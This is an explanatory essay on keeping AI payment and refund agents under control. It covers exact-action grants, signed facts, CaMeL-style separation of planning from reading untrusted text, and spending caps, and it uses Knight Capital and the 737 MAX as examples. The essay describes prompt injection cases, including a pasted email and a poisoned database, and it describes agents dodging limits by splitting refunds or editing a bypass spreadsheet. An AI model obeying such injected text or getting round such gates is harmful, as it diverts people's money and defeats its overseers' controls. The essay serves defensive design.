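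Approval produces a record but doesn't yet allow payment. The record ties the decision to the action's digest, both policy versions, the evidence, the circumstances and a period of validity. A separate step uses that record to issue a grant. When someone presents the grant, the executing system verifies everything again, then marks the grant as used in the same indivisible step that produces the effect. A used, revoked or expired grant can never become valid again.

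Because of this separation, a buyer can usefully ask vendors which of Wu and colleagues' conformance levels their product meets. A product can reach Level 1 by making sound decisions about exact actions, even if nothing forces the executing system to obey them. Level 2 is the lowest level at which the executing system must require a valid grant.

The company tested a small implementation on one type of action, a transfer of digital currency. It ran 34 fixed test cases, some valid and others with faults such as a malformed request or expired evidence, and all 34 produced the expected decision and reason. Another 15 checks covered the life of a grant, such as whether the system refused an expired one, and all passed. In each of 100 trials, the company sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, it attempted a revocation and a payment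 at the same time, and no payment went through after a revocation had taken effect.

These results show that the rules are precise enough to run, but, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, they are weak evidence that the design would work in a real payment system. The 3,200 simultaneous attempts all went through one lock in one computer's memory, and the "payment" was a test effect in the same program, so a correct lock had to produce exactly one success per trial. Real refunds involve several servers and another company's payment network. The tests did catch one disagreement during development, over whether an empty payee field was a malformed request or a departure from the intent.

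Requiring circumstances to stay the same could also cause approved refunds to fail. In the paper's transfer example, the recorded circumstances include the account balance, and the executing system must refuse to pay if any of them have changed. Suppose other payments leave the retailer's account at random, averaging 20 a minute, and ten seconds pass between approval and refund. The chance that no other payment changes the balance in that time is e^(−20 × 10/60), or about 3.6 per cent, so roughly 96 per cent of the grants would fail. The retailer should record only circumstances that matter to the particular refund, such as whether the order already has one, and check separately that the account holds enough money.

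Recording the order's refund status also helps prevent duplicate refunds. Each grant can be used only once, but an agent that asks twice can receive two grants for the same refund. The first payment changes the order's status, so it no longer matches the status recorded for the other grant, and the executing system refuses that grant.

### Signed facts from independent sources

A gate needs facts, such as whether a parcel came back or a doctor holds a licence. If the agent supplies those facts, the gate has no independent check on the agent's claims. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that each fact come from a separate authority, as it often does when people do the work. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs and a valid registration. A different institution vouches for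 each of these, without anyone monitoring what the doctor is thinking.

In this design the agent cannot carry out the action itself. It sends a request to a central hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of the facts it needs. The agent collects a statement of each fact from the responsible source, which signs the statement with its own key. The signature covers the fact, the identifier and an expiry time. The agent delivers the signed statements to the hub, which verifies the signatures, rejects any statement that has expired or carries another request's identifier, and applies a fixed policy to the rest. If the policy permits the action, the hub performs it or issues a narrow permission for it, and otherwise it refuses the request.

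For example, an agent that wants to release new software might need signed statements from the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner. The sample policy requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80 per cent of the code, that at least two people approved the change and left no comments unresolved, and that the scan found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent can present these statements but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the signing keys.

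In the example, the signed test result contains the pass and the coverage figure, but neither it nor the random identifier includes the version of the software that the system tested. Unless the hub keeps its own record of the version and every source checks it, an agent could have one version tested and release another. The remedy is to put a digest of the exact action in every signed statement, as Wu and colleagues do when they tie evidence to one transfer.

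Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept but reports no tests of it, so its error rates and delays are unknown. The method also suits some decisions better than others, because it needs sources that have the facts. A warehouse can sign a statement that a parcel arrived, but no institution can do the same for a customer's claim that her kettle was already cracked when she opened the box. The retailer has only her photograph and somebody's judgement of it.

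Each additional source a gate needs makes an outage more likely to block it. If a gate needs three sources and each is available 99.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three are available 98.5 per cent of the time. Of 100,000 requests, the gate would refuse about 1,500 only because of an outage. A retailer can retry refused refunds an hour later, but a benefits office has to consider which actions the gate should block. If the gate controls new deductions, an outage leaves claimants with their usual money, but if it controls each regular payment, an outage leaves 1,500 people without money for rent. Regular payments should therefore continue unless an official has validly stopped them.

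### A $120 refund at the gate

Suppose a customer sends back a coffee grinder that cost $120 and asks the retailer's agent for a refund. The retailer uses exact grants and signed facts together. Its root policy allows refunds of up to $200 an order, paid only to a card in the customer's name. Its operational policy, now at version 17, also requires that the warehouse has received the goods.

The agent proposes a complete action, a $120 refund on order 7731 to the card ending 4417. It then collects three signed statements. The order system confirms that the customer paid $120 with that card and has had no refund. The login service confirms that she proved her identity within the last 15 minutes. The warehouse confirms that it scanned the returned parcel at 9:40. At 10:05 the gate verifies the signatures, finds that the refund meets both policies, and issues a grant that expires at 10:10.

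A minute later the agent presents the grant to the payment service, which holds the only key to the payment account. The service calculates the digest of the requested refund and compares it with the digest in the grant. It confirms that the policy versions are still current, the evidence is still valid and nobody has refunded the order in the meantime. It then pays $120 and marks the grant as used. If the agent's software crashes and the agent presents the grant again, the service rejects it.

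Now suppose the payee changes between approval and payment. The cause could be a software fault, or a message that tricked the agent.

| | Approved at 10:05 | Presented at 10:06 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 7731 | 7731 |
| Amount | $120 | $120 |
| Payee | Card ending 4417 | Card ending 8820 |
| Operational policy | Version 17 | Version 17 |
| Grant | Unused, expires 10:10 | Unused, expires 10:10 |

The digests no longer match, so the payment service refuses the refund without needing to check whose card ends in 8820. Even if it is the customer's other card, which the root policy would allow, the agent has to propose a new refund and go through the whole check again, because the gate never approved a refund to that card. If the card belongs to somebody else, the gate refuses at that stage, provided it can verify the cardholder's name.

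An ordinary access key with a $200 limit would have let this payment through, because it doesn't restrict who gets the money.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta, two of whom work at eBay, point out in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) that a refund within an agent's limit may still need a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or may fall in a period when the company has suspended such payments. Their AgentBound framework checks each action against three sets of rules. The first defines the agent's delegated authority, the second contains its owner's instructions about when to act and when to ask, and the third describes what the action does on the receiving system, including whether anyone can reverse it. Each set produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the framework applies the strictest one.

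Suppose the customer has had four refunds this month, and the retailer's rules require a manager to review the fifth. The refund is within the agent's authority and the payment system accepts it, but the combined verdict is "review", so it can go ahead only if the manager approves. A $900 refund would exceed the agent's authority, and the manager's approval under this rule wouldn't change that. In Kaul and colleagues' scheme, an approval satisfies the review requirement without enlarging the agent's authority, so somebody with the power to authorise $900 would still have to do so. This prevents a common failure in offices, where people gradually come to treat a signature confirming that somebody has looked at a case as permission for things it was never meant to authorise.

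### Harm that passes the gate

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the warehouse scans a parcel with a brick in it, its statement that a parcel arrived is true and the gate works correctly, but the retailer still pays $120. Both Wu and colleagues and Salfeld-Nebgen concede that their designs can't establish whether evidence is true. The retailer can get better evidence by having the warehouse open the box, but this costs more, so it is more worthwhile for a $2,000 camera than for a $20 mug.

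The gate also relies on the statement of intent being correct. If the agent misunderstands a customer who has two open returns and proposes the wrong one from the start, the digest protects the wrong refund just as it would the right one. Wu and colleagues leave the translation of ordinary language into a structured intent outside their design. This is reasonable in a technical specification, but an AI agent will make many of its mistakes in that translation. For large or irreversible actions, a sensible precaution is to show the person the final action in plain words and have them confirm it, as European banks do with the amount and the payee.

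Most organisations will have more trouble with coverage, because a gate stops only the actions that pass through it. Wu and colleagues warn that an agent might reach an administrative interface, use a different tool or hold credentials of its own, and their specification can't rule any of this out for a particular company. For example, the retailer might put a gate on the agent's refund tool while its accounts department also uploads a spreadsheet of manual refunds every night. If the agent can edit that spreadsheet, it can add a refund and the money goes out without a grant. Salfeld-Nebgen's design has a related weakness, since it governs only the actions that somebody has classified as high-risk.

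To find these routes, a company has to list every program, file and person that can make a payment leave the account, because testing the gate won't reveal the routes. It should then try to send a small payment along each route without a grant, and treat any payment that arrives as evidence of a gap in the controls. The company has to repeat the exercise whenever it gives the agent a new tool, because each tool may open another route.

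Facts can also change between the check and the payment. Suppose a warehouse worker opens the parcel 30 seconds after the gate approves the refund and finds the brick. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the signed statement remains good until it expires, so the refund may still go out. A shorter expiry time narrows the gap, and the paper suggests a final check immediately before execution for facts that can change abruptly. Wu and colleagues more strictly require that verifying the conditions, using up the grant and producing the effect count as one indivisible step. A recheck followed by a payment doesn't meet this requirement, because something could still change in between.

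The retailer can achieve this for records in its own database but not for a payment that another company processes. If the connection drops just after the payment service sends the instruction, the retailer can't tell whether the $120 has gone. If the service sends the instruction again, the retailer may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing. The usual solution is to send the grant's number with the payment, so the payment company can recognise and ignore a repeated instruction. This prevents double payment, but it doesn't let anybody recall the money when the worker finds the brick, so the retailer still has to accept a short period in which its information may be out of date.

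The most difficult cases are those in which every step is permitted. For example, the $900 refund for the dead laptop exceeds the agent's $200 limit, but if the gate checks each refund separately, the agent can pay the full amount in five refunds of $180. The retailer can easily fix this case by having the gate add up all the refunds on an order. But the gate can only add up what its designer thought to count. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the design doesn't stop an agent that breaks a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps, and recommends human review of novel or unusual patterns as an additional safeguard.

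Such harm doesn't require an agent with a harmful goal. For example, software at the benefits office might notice that a claimant's records don't match and write to her for payslips, using an address she left two years ago. After 28 days it records that she hasn't replied. It then estimates her fortnightly earnings from her annual pay, as Robodebt did, and proposes a debt of £1,400. Each step is within the software's permissions, and the gate receives signed, true statements that the letter went out, that no reply came and that the tax office holds that annual figure. If the policy requires only those facts, the gate approves the debt. To prevent this, the policy has to require evidence of what she earned in each fortnight, which none of the earlier steps produced.

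## Keeping text the model reads from directing its actions

A gate checks what the refund agent proposes, but the model produces the proposal after reading text that other people wrote. Suppose a customer wants $120 back for her coffee grinder and pastes an email about the return into her message. The email contains a line telling whatever software handles the refund to pay a different card. A human clerk would probably find this odd and ignore it. But the model receives the retailer's instructions, her message and the pasted email as one run of text, and it may follow the line as if the retailer had written it.

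Security engineers call this prompt injection. The stranger who wrote the line has no authority over the retailer's money, but can use the agent's authority if the agent follows the line. Older software had a similar fault, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data, because it takes in both as ordinary language.

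### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to write the debugging output to it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

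The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, for another purpose. Hardy explained that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. The code had been correct until somebody added the licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and a ban on writing to other directories would have blocked legitimate uses.

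Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct output to it.

The refund agent is in a similar position because it gets its authority from the retailer but reads text from anybody. Its position is worse in one respect, since injected text can give an agent a whole new task, while the Tymshare user could only choose where the output went.

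### What untrusted text may do

Text from an unauthorised source may therefore inform an action but not authorise it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, asks them to test that "untrusted content cannot authorize sensitive actions". Under this rule, an anonymous letter in a benefits file can prompt an officer to ask the claimant a question, but it can't stop her payments.

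Most actions have several parts, and the rule applies to each separately. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, when the invoice also contains an instruction to pay account C. The agent can use the amount stated in the invoice, but only the user can decide which account gets paid.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that keeps the text an agent reads from authorising its actions. An error log may identify the file that a coding agent needs to repair, but it may not mark the repair as approved. Trusted code can check a file path from the log and release it for use only in the "file" field. The agent can also quote the log in a comment, but the quoted text cannot authorise anything, and any program that later reads the comment must treat that text as untrusted.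 In 400 coding trials, no unauthorised action passed the gate and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. The gate does not account for all of the other 169 results, since agents also fail such tasks for ordinary reasons.

This design also treats a choice as untrusted if untrusted text influenced it. For example, if a stranger's text caused the agent to choose the refund tool, that choice is untrusted even though the tool's name came from the retailer's own list. This standard is right but hard to apply when one model has read everything, because any part of the text could have affected any part of the proposal.

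Telling the model who wrote each passage doesn't keep untrusted text from directing its actions. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave several models 450 controlled tasks with trusted and untrusted versions of the same evidence. The two versions led to different actions in only 5.4 per cent of cases where the evidence competed with other evidence, and in 1.7 per cent of cases where it supported other evidence. The models detected the cues about the source, but untrusted evidence still influenced their actions.

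### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. It develops a proposal that the programmer Simon Willison made in 2023 for using two models with different privileges. For the refund agent, the retailer's standing request might be "if this message asks for a refund that our policy allows, pay it to the card used for the order". CaMeL would then work as follows:

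1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the customer's message. It writes a short program that extracts the order number, looks up the order, checks eligibility and pays.
2. A quarantined model reads the message and returns the values the program needs. It has no tools, so if it obeys the injected line it can return a false value but can't make a payment.
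3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may see it, and values calculated from others inherit their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The retailer's policy could require that the payee come from the order system.

The injected line can't add a payment, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing that line. If the program took the payee from the message, the payee's label would show this and the interpreter would refuse the payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also gives an altered recipient address as an example of what the labels can catch.

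The labels matter because a fixed plan protects only the choice of steps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. In 97, the attack needed a step that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within the plan, for example by changing where an expected payment went.

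Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the runs with the label policies off and 37.5 per cent with them on. The margins of error are wide with only 16 tasks, but a second model also scored 37.5 per cent with the policies on. No attack succeeded in any completed run with the policies on, and one in 240 succeeded against GPT-5.2 with them off. The policies therefore added little security against these attacks and prevented CaMeL from completing many tasks. An attacker who knew the retailer's plan would target the values instead, which the policies are meant to stop.

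Neither setting shows what an unprotected agent would have done. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL, using five models on 112 industrial-maintenance tasks with the label policies off. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a lookup showed that the task needed another step, the program couldn't add one. On a separate set of tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL reduced the attackers' success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent.

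In the same test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no protection, but this doesn't show that better models will make these designs unnecessary. The result is compatible with a true attack success rate of 0.4 per cent, which would give an attacker who made 500 independent attempts an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also change their approach when it fails, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which every leading model failed at least sometimes. A retailer could reasonably rely on a strong model and a gate for $120 refunds, but it should also separate the planning from the reading for $50,000 supplier payments.

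### Gaps in the separation

CaMeL trusts whatever it receives as the user's request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also identifies this gap. If the retailer passes the customer's message to the planning model as the request, the injected line reaches the one model CaMeL was meant to shield. The retailer has to write its own request and treat everything from the customer as untrusted, even if she has proved her identity.

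The same mistake can occur between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages, each using CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague, but somebody had planted an instruction in the database to send the data elsewhere too. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the extra email to its plan.

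Their remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. With this change, no planted attack succeeded in their tests, but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. A retailer needs the same separation if one agent summarises customers' messages and another pays refunds.

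Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The leading models kept at most 57 per cent of their performance under this design. An attacker couldn't add steps to the program, but could use a fake cookie notice to send the agent down an existing branch and on to a malicious site.

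Partial copies of CaMeL may not work. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate on computer commands that borrowed CaMeL's policies but left out its interpreter and quarantined model. The gate did not measurably reduce the attackers' success rate, but using a model trained to resist injected instructions did. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptation, so the result isn't evidence against the full design, but a company shouldn't assume that a product described as "CaMeL-style" offers the same protection.

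*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies that take effect once an agent has read untrusted text. One prohibits consequential actions from then on, and the other is based on the source of each value. Both kept attackers' success rate below 1 per cent when combined with AgentDojo's own defence. The blanket prohibition suits an assistant that summarises web pages, but it would stop a refund agent from paying anyone, because the agent has to read the customer's message first.

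### The refund under each design

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns for building an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

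Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a coarser test. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The refund agent has all three. An agent that needs all three requires supervision by a person or "another reliable means of validation".

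The table follows the $120 refund through each design. It assumes that the gate can't tell whose card the stranger named.

| Design | How the agent handles the refund | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | One model reads the message and fills in the payee | The stranger's card |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "refund to original card" | The wrong choice from the list |
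| Plan then execute | The model fixes the steps before it reads the message | The stranger's card, if the plan takes the payee from the message |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each message and returns only "refund request" or "other" | A wrong classification |
| Dual model | The planning model passes the payee on without seeing it | The stranger's card, if the payee comes from the message |
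| Code then execute, with CaMeL's labels | The interpreter refuses a payee that came from the message | A false reason for the refund |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the message before the model writes its reply | The stranger's card, if the model chose the payee before the deletion |
| Rule of Two | A person or another reliable check approves the payment | Anything the approver misses |

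In several rows the danger comes from letting the message supply the payee. The retailer can remove that danger by giving the refund tool no payee field. The tool then accepts an order number and an amount, and always pays the card on the order. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the order now determines both what the agent may refund and where the money goes. A customer whose card has expired would have to log in and register a new one herself. The tool must also check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, or injected text could still make the agent refund somebody else's order.

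These designs do not detect lies. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes injected instructions from text that contains no instructions but still distorts the model's judgement. For example, a false but convincing account of a cracked kettle can lead the agent to issue a refund even though it contains no instructions.

### "Pay this invoice"

The main objection to separation is that people often want an agent to act on what a document contains. Someone who asks an agent to pay an invoice may not know the supplier's account number, and the invoice is the obvious place to find it. In Garby and colleagues' tests, three of the 16 banking tasks required the agent to read a file and act on it. CaMeL's strict policies made many tasks impossible.

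The Randori agent lets its planning model approve a particular use of untrusted data before anyone has read that data. With one model, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs when such approval was allowed and 30 when it wasn't. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both were on a task that told the agent to pay as a file instructed, so the attacker could redirect the payment by replacing the file's contents. A label recording where text came from can't distinguish the real instructions from the replacement, because both came from the same file. CaMeL's developers treat such cases as outside what their system is meant to prevent.

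The objection therefore holds for requests as broad as "do what this file says", but most people who ask an agent to pay an invoice mean something narrower. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* lets a user delegate trust to a document within a stated scope, and a business can usually state that scope in advance.

A fixed payee list limits which accounts a payment can go to. The invoice can identify the supplier, but the payment system takes the account number from the company's own records. An instruction injected into the invoice to pay a different account then fails unless that account is already on the list. The invoice could still give the wrong supplier or an inflated amount, so the system should also match it to a purchase order.

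Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company can ask a person to confirm only bank details that have changed. If 30 of the 2,000 invoices it receives in a month contain new bank details, that person has 30 changes to confirm. They must call the supplier on the number already on file, because a fraudster who changed the account number on an invoice could have changed the phone number too.

Narrower tasks also help when the document is not malicious. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into contracts. If the agent's task covers only invoices that match an approved purchase order, the renewal goes to an employee.

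One drawback of these measures is that a new supplier may wait a day for its first payment. They also don't help with a request such as "go through my inbox and deal with whatever needs doing", because the user can't list in advance the payees and actions that the emails will require. An agent can still read that inbox and draft replies and payments, but it should send each one only after the user approves it.

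## Limiting size, speed and repetition

A refund agent that ignores injected instructions can still misread the returns policy. A gate that checks refunds one at a time may then approve thousands that the retailer doesn't owe, each modest and sent to the right customer. To contain that loss, the retailer has to limit how much the agent can pay, how fast and how many times, whether or not any single refund is correct.

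### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of orders that no customer had placed, and the firm lost more than $460 million on the resulting trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to SMARS, a program that received customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders for the exchanges.

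In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a running count of shares traded to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

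When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without the count, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Those trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 per trade, so a limit on order size would probably have caught very little.

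From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

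Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. A working $2 million limit would have stopped the router in under a second. That limit may be too tight for a firm of Knight's size, but even a $50 million limit would have stopped the router in about 20 seconds. With the $50 million limit, the loss would have been about $3.5 million if it had stayed in proportion to the positions.

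### Checks before an order leaves the firm

American brokers were already under a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to do the following before an order reaches the market:

- Reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
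- Reject orders outside set limits on price or size, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker therefore can't rely on a customer with its own trading software to police itself, and the customer can't loosen the limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

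Most of Knight's checks came before orders reached SMARS, so they couldn't catch an error that began inside it. One price check applied within SMARS, but it didn't cover the 212 orders, because they were for the opening auction and Knight had received them before the market opened. Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders. It also didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, although another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete.

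Knight had missed an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly quoted prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking what would stop a wrong order from a different one. The SEC was right to criticise this narrow response, because a capital threshold can limit losses from a bug that nobody predicted.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's trading loss was nearly 40 times that amount. The firm therefore had a strong financial reason to install a working threshold but hadn't done so. This is a discouraging precedent for organisations whose errors cost other people money, because they have less financial reason to install one.

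The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes an effective kill functionality as essential for managing risk. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client produced each order, so that it can stop one of them without stopping all its trading.

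A kill function can't reverse a completed trade, and Knight had made 4 million of them. Cancelling the remaining orders would also have done little if SMARS had sent more. The EU rules address this with a separate throttle, which disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event. Firms must also test their systems every year at twice the heaviest volume of the previous six months, which might well have exposed Knight's slow monitoring screen.

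Exchanges need their own kill function so that they can stop a firm whose own has failed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks but is technically unable to cancel them itself, or when erroneous duplicates fill the order book.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow, so Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS. When the wing met the air at too steep an angle (a high angle of attack), MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

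Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, identified several flaws in the original design of MCAS. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated on the Lion Air aircraft. While the sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS reset each time a pilot corrected the stabiliser with the electric trim switch and then released the switch, and it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a further increment regardless of its current position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column.

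Each increment had also grown during development, so the FAA had initially reviewed a much weaker system than the one Boeing sold. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* describes an increase after that review from roughly 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees in a cycle of about ten seconds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), a government inspector general found that Boeing increased the system's power in 2016 without sending the FAA documents detailing the change. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* cites an international review that concluded the certification papers wouldn't have made the FAA's technical staff aware of the system's "limits of authority".

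Boeing also relied on the pilots. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* summarises the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming they would respond within three seconds. Boeing didn't test the full 2.5-degree movement or repeated false activations in a simulator. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it moves about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and the full 2.5 within ten. The House Transportation Committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic".

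The pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of cut-out switches. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash used them and landed safely, and the FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same. After the first crash, it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure, but the second crash came four months later. The FAA then required a design in which safe flight doesn't depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

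In the corrected design, the software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can activate only once for each high-angle event, which ends when the angle has fallen. A pilot can interrupt MCAS, but doing so no longer resets it. The total movement in one event can't exceed 2.5 degrees. A further limit stops MCAS while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. Reaching that limit also switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight.

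Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* states that both sensors must now agree or MCAS shuts down. The FAA describes an exception in which MCAS continues on one sensor if the electronics detect that the other has failed outright, for example through a broken circuit. The FAA accepted this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then make only one limited movement, which made relying on one sensor safer.

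### What the refund agent could lose

The two industries developed much the same controls, and the retailer can copy them. Suppose it now lets its agent issue refunds of up to $500 each.

| Control | Knight in 2012 | 737 MAX as corrected | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each action | Price check that missed these orders | At most 2.5 degrees per activation | $500 a refund |
| Cap on the total | $2 million account limit that blocked nothing | Pilots can always overcome the total movement | $20,000 a day |
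| Limit on rate or repetition | Nothing that stopped the repeats | One activation per high-angle event | 10 refunds a minute |
| Independent second reading | No comparison of orders out with orders in | Second sensor and second computer | Refunds compared with parcels the warehouse received |
| Stop that works without the model | No procedure for disconnecting | Automatic shut-off and cockpit switches | Payment service refuses all the agent's requests |

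The most the retailer can pay out by mistake is either the total budget or the cap on each refund × the number of refunds a minute × the minutes until somebody notices and stops the agent, whichever is smaller. With a $500 cap, 10 refunds a minute and 45 minutes to notice, the agent could pay out $225,000 if there were no budget. A $20,000 daily budget limits the loss to $20,000, which the agent would reach after 40 refunds, or four minutes.

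The retailer has the least control over t. If the fault starts on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the agent could pay out $18 million without a budget. With a budget that refills every midnight, it could still pay out $80,000, because the weekend touches four calendar days. Once the budget runs out, the retailer should copy the European throttle and keep the agent off until a named employee turns it back on. That brings the maximum back to $20,000 if the budget is full when the fault begins and runs out before midnight. If the budget applies to any 24-hour period rather than a calendar day, the $20,000 limit also holds for a fault that begins at 11:58 p.m.

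The budget has to be in the payment service, where the agent can't change it, and every copy of the agent has to share it. The service also has to count refunds as soon as it sends them, before the bank confirms them. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that didn't count orders still waiting to trade, so they understated what the firm had committed.

When a budget is in place, the rate limit mainly gives people time to intervene. At 10 refunds a minute, the agent can spend $20,000 in four minutes, before anyone has read the alert. At one refund a minute, spending that much takes 40 minutes, so an employee who stops the agent after ten saves three quarters of the money.

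None of these caps catches a slow error. If legitimate refunds are low, an agent can overpay by $5,000 a day without reaching the budget, and over 90 days it loses $450,000. The second reading is better suited to catching such errors. If the agent paid refunds on 140 returned parcels this week and the warehouse scanned only 95, somebody should investigate, even if every refund looked correct.

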